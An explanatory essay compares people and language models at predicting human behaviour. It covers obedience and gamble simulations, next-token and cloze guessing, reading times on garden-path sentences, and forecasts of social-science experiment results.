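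In one of the voting studies, students were only slightly better than strangers at predicting whether they would vote. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with what they did, while predictions by other students, who had read five pieces of information about each person's view of the election, reached 0.48. These results suggest that people make poor use of their private information when they forecast their own actions. Dunning also cites research in which roommates and parents predicted the length of a student's romance better than the student did. He says people do know themselves better when it comes to feelings that others can't see, such as doubt and anxiety.

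The choice of behavioural record matters because many surveys ask people what they would do, and the answers are self-predictions. A model that predicted 83% of students would buy a daffodil would match such a survey perfectly but overestimate actual purchases by 40 points. A prediction of 45% would be nearly right about the purchases, yet it would score badly against the survey. A study that scores models against stated intentions therefore measures how well they predict what people say about themselves, which is a legitimate target but different from predicting what people do.

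### Errors that people share

Some of these errors recur across studies. The most familiar is projection, the tendency to overestimate how similar others are to oneself. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein studied it using the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. Owners and buyers both overestimated how close the other side's valuation was to their own, and this could cost them money in a market setting. They made this error partly because they mispredicted how much they themselves would value the item in the other role.

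Projecting one's own inclinations onto others can be reasonable. In a volunteer's dilemma, one person has to make a sacrifice for everyone to benefit. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* found that people who were more willing to volunteer also expected the other person to be more willing, especially if that person was close to them. Friends and relatives resemble each other more than strangers do, so one's own inclination is some evidence about theirs, but it is a mistake to give it too much weight.

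People tend instead to exaggerate their differences with political opponents. In *The Perception Gap* (2019), Daniel Yudkin, Stephen Hawkins and Tim Dixon surveyed about 2,100 American adults on their own views and on what they thought the other party's supporters believed. Democrats and Republicans estimated that about 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when the real share was about 30%. Language models are also commonly tested on estimating how a group's survey answers divide, and a model that was 15 points off would have done better than these respondents did on average.

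Another common error is to underestimate how much circumstances affect behaviour. Milgram's forecasters did this, but people can allow for circumstances when the situation is ordinary and they are predicting someone else. In one of the studies Dunning describes, a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces in front of students who were either alone or in a group of three. Being in a group lowered the share who helped from 50% to 23%. Students who only read about the situation predicted a fall from 72% to 50% among others, but said that they themselves would be about 90% likely to help either way. Their forecast for others was off by only 5 points on the size of the fall (22 against 27), but by 22 and 27 points on the two rates. Their predictions would therefore have been useful for judging whether group size matters, but not for estimating how many people help. They may have done so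 much better than the Yale seniors because most students have probably seen a group in which everyone waits for someone else to act, whereas few have had a scientist order them to hurt a stranger.

People also expect others to be more rational than they are, at least about risk. A risk-neutral person values a gamble at its expected value, so she is indifferent between a sure $5 and a 50% chance of $10. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2006 experiment in which David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich had people choose between gambles and predict other people's choices. People predicted that others would avoid or seek risk in the same situations as they did, but less strongly, so their predictions were closer to risk neutrality than their choices were.

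People can expect others to be too rational without expecting them to be selfish. In a dictator game, one person receives money and decides how much to give to someone else, who has no say. *Humans expect generosity* found that the most common prediction was an equal split, and only about 10–15% of participants in most conditions expected the dictator to give nothing. People therefore expect too much rationality in calculations with odds and payoffs, but not in the sense of expecting others to keep the money.

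### What pooling can and cannot repair

Averaging many people's predictions removes the errors that differ from person to person and keeps the ones they share. Suppose every forecaster has the same bias b, plus an individual error with a standard deviation of s that averages zero and is independent of everyone else's. The expected squared error of the average of N forecasts is then

b² + s²/N.

If b is 10 percentage points and s is 20, a single forecaster's typical (root mean square) error is 22.4 points. The average of 25 forecasters has a typical error of 10.8 points. Adding thousands more forecasters would reduce that to about 10, but not below.

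The guesses in Francis Galton's classic example from 1907 had very little shared bias. As Aher and colleagues recount, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds, but the median was only 9 pounds off, an error of less than 1%. Crowds do badly on other questions. In a later study that Aher and colleagues also report, 52 people answered general-knowledge questions. Their median estimate of the melting point of aluminium was 240°C, when the right answer is 660°C. Their median estimate of the length of a year on Mars was 365 days, the length of a year on Earth, when the right answer is 687 days.

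Milgram's forecasters are an extreme case because they hardly differed from one another, so nearly all of their error was shared. Their average forecast of 1.2% was slightly less accurate than the least optimistic student's forecast of 3%.

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested whether pooling people's forecasts of the effects of incentives makes them more accurate. Nearly 10,000 online workers had ten minutes to alternate between pressing two keys as many times as they could, under 18 different conditions. Some earned money for every hundred presses. Others earned money for a charity, received a small gift or learned how well other people had done. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academic experts the results of three conditions that differed only in pay, and asked them to forecast the average number of presses in the other 15. The average of the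 experts' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Researchers with more citations or a higher academic rank did no better than others. As a group, the experts forecast the number of presses more accurately than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ordering the conditions from least to most effective.

Even so, a sizeable share of the experts wrongly expected that very low pay would put people off and make them work less hard than they would for nothing. The experts had three known results to give them a scale, which Milgram's students lacked, so this contest shows how well people can predict under good conditions.

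A paper that finds a model less accurate than the pooled prediction of 208 experts has therefore not shown that the model is less accurate than a single expert. Pooling has limits for models too, because averaging a hundred answers from the same model removes most of the sampling randomness but leaves any bias in place.

### Do models resemble behaviour or expectations?

People mispredict others in consistent ways, so a model trained on what people write could have learned either how people behave or how they think others behave. Obedience is a good test of which it learned, because 65% of people obeyed, while people expected about 1% to.

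Aher and colleagues simulated Milgram's experiment with a version of GPT-3, an early model. The model wrote what each of 100 named participants did at each step, and a program added the accomplice's reactions and the experimenter's orders. A further prompt classified each action as giving the shock or refusing. Of the 100 simulated participants, 75 went to the end, and 23 of the 25 who stopped did so after the 300-volt level. This is close to Milgram's actual result, in which 65% of 40 participants went to the end, and far from what people had forecast. With samples of these sizes, the difference between 75% and 65% could be chance.

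Leakage is an obvious explanation, since the training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's study, which is among the most famous in psychology. To check, Aher and colleagues wrote a new scenario in which the participant has to keep a sleepy driver awake by submerging him in water. Again, 75 of 100 simulated participants obeyed to the end. This makes it less likely that the model was reproducing a memorised result, but the new scenario has the same structure, including a victim who stops responding after the twentieth step, and it wasn't tested on real people. The comparison with the Yale seniors is also unfair, because they had to predict the result before it was published.

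In the same series of tests, the models also failed in the opposite direction. They answered general-knowledge questions as 1,500 simulated people, with instructions to guess if unsure. Real people's estimates of the melting point of aluminium varied very widely, but at least half of the simulated people in ChatGPT's and GPT-4's samples gave exactly 660°C. Aher and colleagues called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion". They suspected that the later training that makes chatbots helpful and truthful was the cause, because an older model without it gave a median of 435°C and a wide spread.

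Extra knowledge doesn't necessarily make a simulated person more rational in other ways. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people often reject unfair ones. The largest model Aher and colleagues tested on this game reproduced the human pattern. Its simulated responders rarely accepted offers of $1 or less and almost always accepted offers of $5 or more.

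### Gambles

Liu and colleagues studied the question for choices under risk. They used 9,831 problems from a dataset called choices13k. In each problem, at least 15 people had chosen between two gambles, five times each. Liu and colleagues gave the same problems to models from 2024 and had them predict which gamble a person would choose, predict what percentage of people would choose each one, or make the choice themselves. The models either answered at once or reasoned step by step first.

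With step-by-step reasoning, the predictions of a person's choice had these correlations with people's actual choices and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value:

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
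| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. GPT-4o and the rule of choosing the gamble with the higher expected value each give one answer per problem, so their mean squared difference, 0.028, is the share of problems on which they differed. GPT-4o thus predicted that a person would choose the gamble with the lower expected value in about 3% of problems. Most people chose that gamble in 26% of problems. GPT-4o's predictions were much closer to expected value than Llama-3-70B's, but no closer to people's choices.

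Without the reasoning step, the models' answers were less rational but no closer to people's. GPT-4-Turbo did best: its answers had a correlation of 0.60 with people's and 0.41 with expected value. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to its answers, and the best fit was a mixture in which the model usually weighted outcomes by their probabilities but sometimes ignored the probabilities.

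The wording of the task made little difference to the main result. When GPT-4o reasoned and then chose for itself, its choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value and 0.61 with people's choices. Asking for percentages instead of single answers lowered its correlation with expected value to 0.85 and, as one would expect, reduced the mean squared error against the real shares from 0.16 to 0.13. Describing the person as a man or woman of a certain age changed almost nothing. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o that the chooser was a monkey, its predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with real people's choices, compared with about 0.53 to 0.55 when it was told that the chooser was a person.

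The prompts may have pushed the models towards expected value by describing the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". Taken literally, that goal is a good reason to work out which gamble pays more on average. The models predicted somewhat less rational choices for the monkey, even though its prompt stated the same goal, so the phrase isn't the whole explanation, but testing the prompts without it would be a useful check.

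The more serious limitation is that no human participants predicted these choices. The 0.48 comes from people who performed the task, so it doesn't measure how well people predict others' choices. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and point to Faro and Rottenstreich's finding that people's predictions also lean towards risk neutrality. Human predictions might have had a correlation with expected value of 0.6 or of 0.9, and whether the models' error is unusual depends on that figure. The results show that these models were wrong about people in a consistent direction, but not that they were worse than people at this task.

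### Reading preferences from choices

For the reverse task, Liu and colleagues did have human answers, from a 2017 experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues. Participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between sets of items, and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked an item, X. The items were candies for some participants and electric shocks for others. Someone who takes one candy over a bag of two others must like it a good deal, but taking one shock instead of two reveals much less.

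The rational way to make such inferences starts by assuming that a person picks option j with probability exp(Uⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(Uₖ) over all the options k, where Uⱼ is the total value to her of the items in option j. The observer doesn't know these values, so he considers many possible sets of them and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that make the observed choice likely. He can then rank the choices by X's expected value to the chooser after seeing each one, or by the probability that X is her favourite. On the candies, both methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with people's, so people reasoned almost exactly as if the person they were watching chose rationally.

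The models couldn't rank 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had them compare all 1,081 pairs and built the ranking from the results. They shuffled the colours and the order of the options, partly so that a model trained on the original study couldn't simply repeat its results. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's on the candies and 0.87 on the shocks. Without reasoning, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51. People's rankings departed further from the rational ones on the shocks than on the candies, and on the shocks GPT-4o's rankings were closer to people's (0.87) than to those of either rational method (0.68 and 0.74). The assumption that others choose rationally therefore doesn't fully explain why GPT-4o interpreted their choices much as people did.

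Here people and models had the same task, and the models' results were very close to people's. Liu and colleagues conclude that models have absorbed people's expectations about others more than people's actual behaviour. The inference results support this well, but it is still a conjecture for the gambles because the data on human expectations are missing. The obedience and ultimatum simulations also followed actual behaviour, which suggests that whether models reflect expectations or behaviour depends on what people have written about the situation.

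### Newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tested the choices models make themselves. In a gambling task, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that DeepSeek and one of OpenAI's models chose almost deterministically by expected value, while people and the other models varied more. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning moved models towards maximising value, and that they then gave losses little of the extra weight that people give them.

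*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a version of prospect theory to choices by people and by recent models. One parameter measures how consistently the chooser takes the option that the theory rates higher. For people, it was moderate for gains and close to zero for losses. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, it was in the hundreds for both gains and losses. For GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, it was 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses when the prompt stated the odds, a lopsided pattern somewhat like people's. When the prompt left the odds implicit, the pattern reversed, to 0.01 for gains and 39 for losses.

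The trend varies by task. Bini and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. On questions of preference, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. On questions of belief, where there is a correct way to reason, advanced models often gave the rational answer. This resembles the hyper-accuracy of the earlier simulations, since the models differ most from people where people make mistakes.

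Models can also make human-like choices through a different process from people's. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products in about 140,000 trials. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. All 12 models chose the premium version more often for treats, on average more than twice as often. People shift in the same direction. According to the theory the paper tested, this happens because a treat makes people care less about price and more about quality. The models showed both changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt. No people answered the new questions, so the comparison with humans relies on the theory and earlier experiments.

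These results don't show how newer models expect people to choose. A person who always works out the expected value may know that others don't, and the same could be true of a model. GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices and its own choices both followed expected value closely, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.93. Researchers could give the choices13k problems to a current model and a group of human predictors to find out whether this is still true of models that reason at much greater length.

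## Contests in guessing the next word

Writing is something people do, so guessing the next word of a text is a way of predicting human behaviour. Most adults can write a sensible paragraph, but few have tried to guess someone else's word by word. Researchers have had both people and language models do this, so these studies include the human predictions that the study of gambles lacked.

### Shannon's game

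*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) describes a version of this game that predates language models. Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage, written with only the 26 letters and the space, one character at a time. After each wrong guess, he gave the right character and the person moved on to the next. In one passage, the person guessed 89 of 129 characters (69%) correctly. Mistakes were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

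In another version, the guesser kept guessing until they got the right letter. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five. Shannon was using the guesser to measure the entropy of English, which is the average number of bits (yes-or-no answers) needed to specify each letter when the earlier ones are known.

The number of guesses can only narrow the entropy down to a range. Suppose a guesser needs one guess for 80% of letters, two for 10% and three for 10%. If those odds hold at every letter, the entropy is 0.92 bits per letter. But the same record would result if the guesser were certain of 70% of letters and thought three candidates equally likely for the other 30%, which would make the entropy 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits. The two cases differ in the guesser's confidence at each letter, which Shannon didn't ask about. When his guessers had about 100 earlier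 letters to go on, his range was 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. The lower figure is guaranteed only for an ideal guesser, though rough calculations persuaded him that it also held for his human ones.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested four recent models on Shannon's guessing game, computing each model's score directly from its token probabilities. With 100 characters of context, the models' scores fell within Shannon's range. On ordinary web text, the scores kept improving up to about 10,000 characters of context, far more than Shannon's guessers had. To compare models that divide text into different tokens, Scheibner and colleagues measured length in characters. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a similar solution, reporting bits per character.

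Shannon's range is too wide to settle whether people or models predict better. At 4.5 characters per token, it corresponds to a per-token perplexity between 6.5 and 58. Three of the models in the next experiment fell within that range, with perplexities between 12 and 29 on a large collection of mixed text. The texts also differed, since Shannon's came from a single biography and had no punctuation.

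### Guessing the next token

After a 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro, a figure of 12 circulated for human perplexity, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. The researchers fitted a curve relating the ratings of several weak language models to their perplexity, then extended it well beyond those models to the rating of human text to estimate human perplexity. The figure was therefore based on judgments of people's writing, and the study did not test how well people predict words.

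Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and McLean built a website where people could play against the models on the same kind of text. A player started at a random place in a web page from a collection called OpenWebText and guessed the most likely next token. The site then revealed the right token, and the player guessed the one after it. The 60 players were either staff and advisers of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research or members of a Facebook group for paid tasks. They earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses. Players could not enter line breaks and some other invisible tokens, so the researchers left out the 6.3% of questions with those answers.

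The players were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 56%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), beat every player.

GPT-3 guessed 56% of tokens correctly, so the preceding text must provide enough information for at least that accuracy. At least 27 points of the players' shortfall were therefore avoidable in principle, and not due to unpredictable text. Recovering those points would take a great deal of knowledge, however, because web pages contain more names, places and stock phrases than any one reader knows.

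People write better than GPT-2 but are worse at predicting the next word. Shlegeris and colleagues suggest this is because a writer has to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, even when they differ only in details of style and wording that don't affect coherence.

### Getting probabilities out of people

Guessing the most likely next token tests only part of what a language model learns, because the model is scored in training on the probability it gave the token that came next. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the same distinction about Shannon's game, where players try to find the right letter, not say how probable it is. Comparing people with models on perplexity, which is another way of expressing log loss, requires knowing the probability people gave the right token. Asking them about that token directly would give the answer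 away, and nobody can write down probabilities for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens at every point in a text.

Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to compare two tokens at a time. If we know how likely every token is relative to the right one, we can work out the right one's probability, because all the probabilities add up to 1. In the textbook example from earlier, "So long and thanks for" continues with "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08). Compared with "all", "the" is 0.75 times as likely, "your" 0.34 times and "that" 0.18 times, while "all" itself counts as 1. These ratios add up to 2.27, and 1/2.27 is 0.44. In general, if h(x) is a person's probability for token x and y is the right token,

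h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)], summed over all tokens x.

This would still take about 50,000 comparisons per token. Most tokens are so unlikely that they add almost nothing to the sum, so the researchers sampled the alternatives from GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model, using its probabilities, g(x). To correct for drawing likely tokens more often, they divided each ratio by g(x), so a token drawn half the time gets a weight of 2 and one drawn 1% of the time gets a weight of 100. The average of the weighted ratios estimates the full sum. To reduce noise, they estimated the difference between people's loss and GPT-2's, then added GPT-2's known loss.

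In the game, 54 people read passages of up to 120 tokens and saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one drawn by GPT-2. They chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that the left-hand token was real. An answer of 80% means the player considers the left-hand token four times as likely to be real as the other. The players made 1,640 comparisons across 120 passages.

A player could exploit knowing that the false token came from GPT-2. If she thought GPT-2's choices were indistinguishable from real text, she would answer 50% every time, revealing nothing about how likely she thought each token was. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by GPT-2's probability for the real token. If h is the player's probability for a token and g is GPT-2's, the chance that x is real and y is false is proportional to h(x)g(y), and the reward in that case is weighted by g(x). In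 the opposite case, the chance is proportional to h(y)g(x) and the weight is g(y). Both products contain g(x)g(y), so GPT-2's probabilities cancel. With a logarithmic reward, the best answer is then h(x)/(h(x) + h(y)), whatever the player thinks of GPT-2. Honest answers therefore earn the highest expected reward if players understand the rule, but some found it hard to understand.

By this method too, people did worse than GPT-2 small.

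### How much of the gap came from the format

This second result is less secure than the accuracy result because it depends heavily on how well people use probabilities. The lowest answer a person could give was 1%, a ratio of 1 to 99. If a person gave that answer for each of the roughly 50,000 wrong tokens, the ratios would add up to about 506, and the formula would give the right token a probability of 0.2%, no matter how sure the person was of it. The real distortion was smaller because GPT-2 mostly drew plausible alternatives.

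Confident mistakes also hurt a group's score badly, because the formula averages ratios. Suppose ten people judge how likely a wrong token is compared with the right one. Nine give the wrong token 10%, a ratio of 1/9, and the tenth gives it 99%, a ratio of 99. The average ratio is 10, as if the group thought the wrong token ten times as likely as the right one.

Shlegeris and colleagues tried to put the models under the same restrictions as the people. They estimated the models' perplexity from the same comparisons and rounded the models' answers to the 11 steps that people could choose from. When they rounded everyone's answers more coarsely, to five steps and then three, the models' scores got much worse while the people's hardly changed. The finer steps evidently carried a lot of information in the models' answers but little in the people's. The ranking stayed the same when they left out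 random halves of the players, so it was not due to a few bad players.

Another error favours people. With only about ten comparisons per passage, the sample often misses the rare tokens that would have added most to the sum, which makes the estimated perplexity too low. In a check on models, using about 40 samples, the error reached half a bit, equivalent to dividing perplexity by 1.4. The estimate for people is therefore unreliable, and their true perplexity could be higher or lower.

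Tokens are an awkward format for people. If a vocabulary splits "carpet" into "car" and "pet", a person who predicts the word correctly must know to enter "car". The website rejected strings that weren't tokens, but the players had not studied the vocabulary. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably. Tokenization may explain this, but the filter also removed many rare names, which the models predict better than people do. In the probability game, keeping only the 84 passages where the correct token was a whole word did not change the main result.

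The players also had little practice. Seven of them made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%, about the same as everyone else. This suggests a few hours of practice don't help much, though it compares different players and doesn't track anyone's improvement. Chess and Go champions have trained for years and outplayed thousands of rivals, and nobody has done that at guessing tokens. The models had trained on this exact task with vastly more text than a person could read. Memorising text seems to have mattered little, since GPT-Neo-125M was right on 48.1% of tokens from its training data and 48.3% of tokens from held-out text.

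Reviewers had asked for several of these checks, and the results made the paper more cautious. In the first version, from 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues reported that people did worse than even a two-layer toy model. They dropped that claim from the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. In its abstract, they give GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large as examples of models that beat people, but in the discussion they allow that some people might overtake GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice. They still consider it very unlikely that even the best people could beat substantially larger models. This seems right, because GPT-3's accuracy was nearly double the players' and accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's skill with probabilities.

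Tokens are the right format for testing whether models are better than people at the task models train on. A fair test of the broader claim that models are better at anticipating what someone will write should let people answer in whole words.

### Whole words

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on the transcript of a half-hour podcast in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. They divided the story into six parts and had 50 people guess every word of each part, with the previous ten words on the screen. People assigned to later parts first listened to the story up to that point. On average, a person guessed 28% of the words correctly, while always guessing "the" would have been right for 6%.

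GPT-2 did about as well as the group and better than the average individual. The group's most common guess and GPT-2's top guess were both right on 27.6% of words. The group alone was right on another 9.2% and GPT-2 alone on another 8.4%, for totals of 36.8% and 36.0%. The average individual scored 28%, which Shlegeris and colleagues mistakenly cite as the combined score of 50 people. Pooling guesses raised people's score by about 9 points. GPT-2 had the advantage of seeing up to 1,024 earlier tokens.

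GPT-2 is weak by current standards, so this tie doesn't mean a group of people would match a newer model. It does show that how far people fall behind a model depends a good deal on the format, the text and the number of people.

Other studies score models on how well they predict people's guesses. In a cloze task, participants fill in the missing word of a sentence, and a word's cloze probability is the share of participants who give it. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared the Pythia family of language models with cloze responses to 3,085 sentence openings, each completed by at least 100 people. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters also favoured "swarm" and "bee",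 along with what were probably the first pieces of "hive" and "wasp".

Larger models matched people's answers better, but even the best model's probabilities had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's. When three quarters of people gave the same word, the model gave it a probability of only about 0.25. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024), an earlier study of several models, found the same underestimation and concluded that models cannot replace people in the cloze task.

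Scoring badly against people's guesses doesn't contradict the models' success at predicting text, because people's guesses differ from what authors write. If everyone thinks "hive" has a 40% chance and every other word less, and everyone names their best guess, then "hive" gets a cloze probability of 100%. A model that matched their beliefs perfectly would seem to underestimate it by 60 percentage points. People don't all answer this way, so the example exaggerates the difference.

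### Predicting how people read

Reading times measure expectation without any guessing, because people generally read a word faster when they expect it. Researchers relate the time to a word's surprisal, which is −log₂ of its probability. One experiment used 216 sets of sentences, and each set placed the same word in contexts that made it more or less predictable. For example, "glasses" is easy to guess after "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear" and hard to guess after "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". People guessed the word about 91% of the time across all the easy contexts, a surprisal of 0.14 bits, and about 1% of the time across all the hard ones, a surprisal of 6.6 bits.

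*Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) tested whether people's guesses or a model's probabilities better predict reading times. GPT-2 small's surprisal predicted the times better than cloze responses did on four of six measures, and there was no significant difference on the other two. Part of the reason is that GPT-2 gives exact probabilities, while each word had only about 40 to 90 human responses, too few to show whether a word nobody guessed had a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million. To remove this advantage, Nair and Oh drew as many words from GPT-2 as there were human responses and counted those instead of using its exact probabilities. The results supported the idea that finer resolution contributes to the model's lead, as does its ability to distinguish between words of similar meaning and between rare words.

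Models that predict text better do not necessarily predict reading times better. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* found that GPT-2 small predicted reading times substantially better than the larger GPT-J and GPT-3. A name or technical term may be quite predictable to a model with very wide knowledge but not to an ordinary reader.

The failure is larger for difficult sentences. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", most readers first assume that the hiker came across the dog, and have to start again when they reach "was". In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading sentences like this one and matching versions without the ambiguity. They took surprisal from 409 versions of language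 models, worked out how it related to reading behaviour in ordinary sentences, and used that relation to predict reading behaviour in the difficult ones.

| Effect of the ambiguity | People | Model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time at the critical word, when readers moved on | 17 ms | 12 ms (GPT-2) |
| Increase in looking back from the critical word | 92% | 8% (largest of any model) |
| Extra time when readers looked back, at the critical word | 313 ms | 29 ms (largest) |
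| Extra time when readers looked back, at the next word | 584 ms | 29 ms (largest) |

The predictions were good when readers kept going but far too low when they went back to reread. Better language models are unlikely to fix this, because larger models trained on more text predicted smaller effects. The ambiguity would have to add about 34 bits of surprisal to reach even the low end of the 584 ms estimate. In the model Timkey and colleagues used for this calculation, the highest surprisal of any word in the experiment's sentences was 25 bits.

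Training models on the human behaviour they are meant to predict may help. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports that models tuned on human reading times for garden-path sentences captured the slowdown on new ones. The tuned models also predicted reading times for ordinary text better than before and kept their general language abilities. A language model can therefore produce probabilities that fit how people read these sentences, but learning to predict text is not enough to make it do so.

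The US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the eye-movement study, describes a practical consequence in *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*. Developers can test the instructions an AI assistant gives on a simulated user, such as someone putting up a shelf. If the instructions don't make clear whether to drill before or after finding the wall stud, a real person may get confused where the simulated one does not, and the test will miss the problem.

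Models that were good at predicting words were poor at predicting when people would reread a sentence, which is a small action. Their lead over people in guessing the next token is therefore weak evidence that they would better predict choices such as whether to help a stranger or take a gamble. People have also had far more practice at anticipating what others will do than at guessing tokens, so they may compete better with models at predicting such choices.

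## Contests in forecasting experimental results

Researchers have also compared how well models and people forecast the results of experiments, which often means judging how others will react to a message. In the *Nature* paper mentioned earlier, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer tested GPT-4 against people on this task.

The first collection held 70 survey experiments run on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, filing their plans before collecting data, so they had less freedom to pick out striking results afterwards. The second collection held 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy is a large experiment that tests many treatments side by side, usually on the same outcome.

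On the 70 experiments, GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the results of the megastudies, but the correlations were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

### From simulated participants to an effect

For each experiment, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the text that participants in one condition saw, and the survey question, and had it estimate how that person would answer. They repeated this for a representative sample of hypothetical Americans in each condition, then compared the simulated answers across conditions to get the predicted effects.

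Suppose an experiment measures support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100 and tests two messages in its favour. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Control | Message A | Message B | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 45 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulated participants | 52 | 60 | 56 | 8 | 4 |

The simulated participants are 7 to 11 points too supportive in every condition. Seven points of that error are common to all conditions, so subtracting the control average removes them. The predicted effects are in the right order but twice the true size. A model can therefore be wrong about how popular a policy is and still help a campaign choose between two messages.

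The human forecasters predicted the results directly, and the researchers pooled their forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues that is an earlier version of the study, gives the number of lay forecasters as 2,659. Both sides had the benefit of averaging, since GPT-4's predictions were averaged over simulated participants and the human predictions over forecasters. The contest therefore doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with one person who reads the same messages.

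### The winner changes with the score

In the working paper, the researchers described GPT-4 as equalling or surpassing human forecasters. In *Nature* they describe its accuracy as similar to theirs, which is the safer claim. The working paper covered a slightly different set of data (476 effects and 105,165 participants), and only there do the following figures appear:

| Score | GPT-4 | Pooled lay forecasts | Better |
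|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the real effects | 0.85 | 0.79 | GPT-4 |
| Error before rescaling, in points | 10.9 | 8.4 | people |
| Error after rescaling, in points | 5.3 | 6.0 | GPT-4 |

Correlation ignores the size of the predictions, so GPT-4 loses nothing for exaggerating. The error before rescaling counts the exaggeration in full, and people win. Rescaling multiplies all of a forecaster's predictions by one number, chosen to bring them as close as possible to the real effects. If the predictions are pᵢ and the real effects tᵢ, the number that minimises the squared error is

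k = Σpᵢtᵢ / Σpᵢ².

For the two invented messages, k is (8 × 4 + 4 × 2) / (8² + 4²), or 0.5, and halving the predictions makes them exactly right. In the real data, rescaling cut GPT-4's error by about half and people's by a little under a third, so people's forecasts were evidently on the wrong scale too, though less so than GPT-4's.

A ranking is enough for choosing which messages to pilot, but deciding how many participants to recruit requires an estimate of the effect's size. The number required is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so if a model predicts an effect of 4 points and the true effect is 2, the study needs four times as many people as the prediction implied. Rescaling the predictions can prevent this error, but the researcher has to estimate k from experiments with known results, ideally ones similar to the new study.

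In the working paper, averaging GPT-4's predictions with people's raised the correlation to 0.88, higher than either reached alone, so the two must have made partly different mistakes. Bickley takes this as a reason to use models alongside human forecasters rather than in place of them. He also points out that an accurate ranking can be used to cause harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts may still rank existing ones.

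GPT-4 predicted effects broadly well across demographic groups, but Bickley notes some differences in accuracy, with better predictions for white and Republican samples. An average over the whole population can hide such differences.

### Why simulated effects come out too large

Models often exaggerate effects when they play participants. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) tested GPT-4 as a participant in 154 experiments from leading social science journals. GPT-4 reproduced 76.0% of the 618 main effects but only 47.0% of the 138 interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Just 19.44% of the confidence intervals around its effects contained the original effect size, and most of its effects were above the upper end of the original confidence interval. Journals favour striking results, so published effects tend to be too large already, and GPT-4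 may have overshot the true effects by even more.

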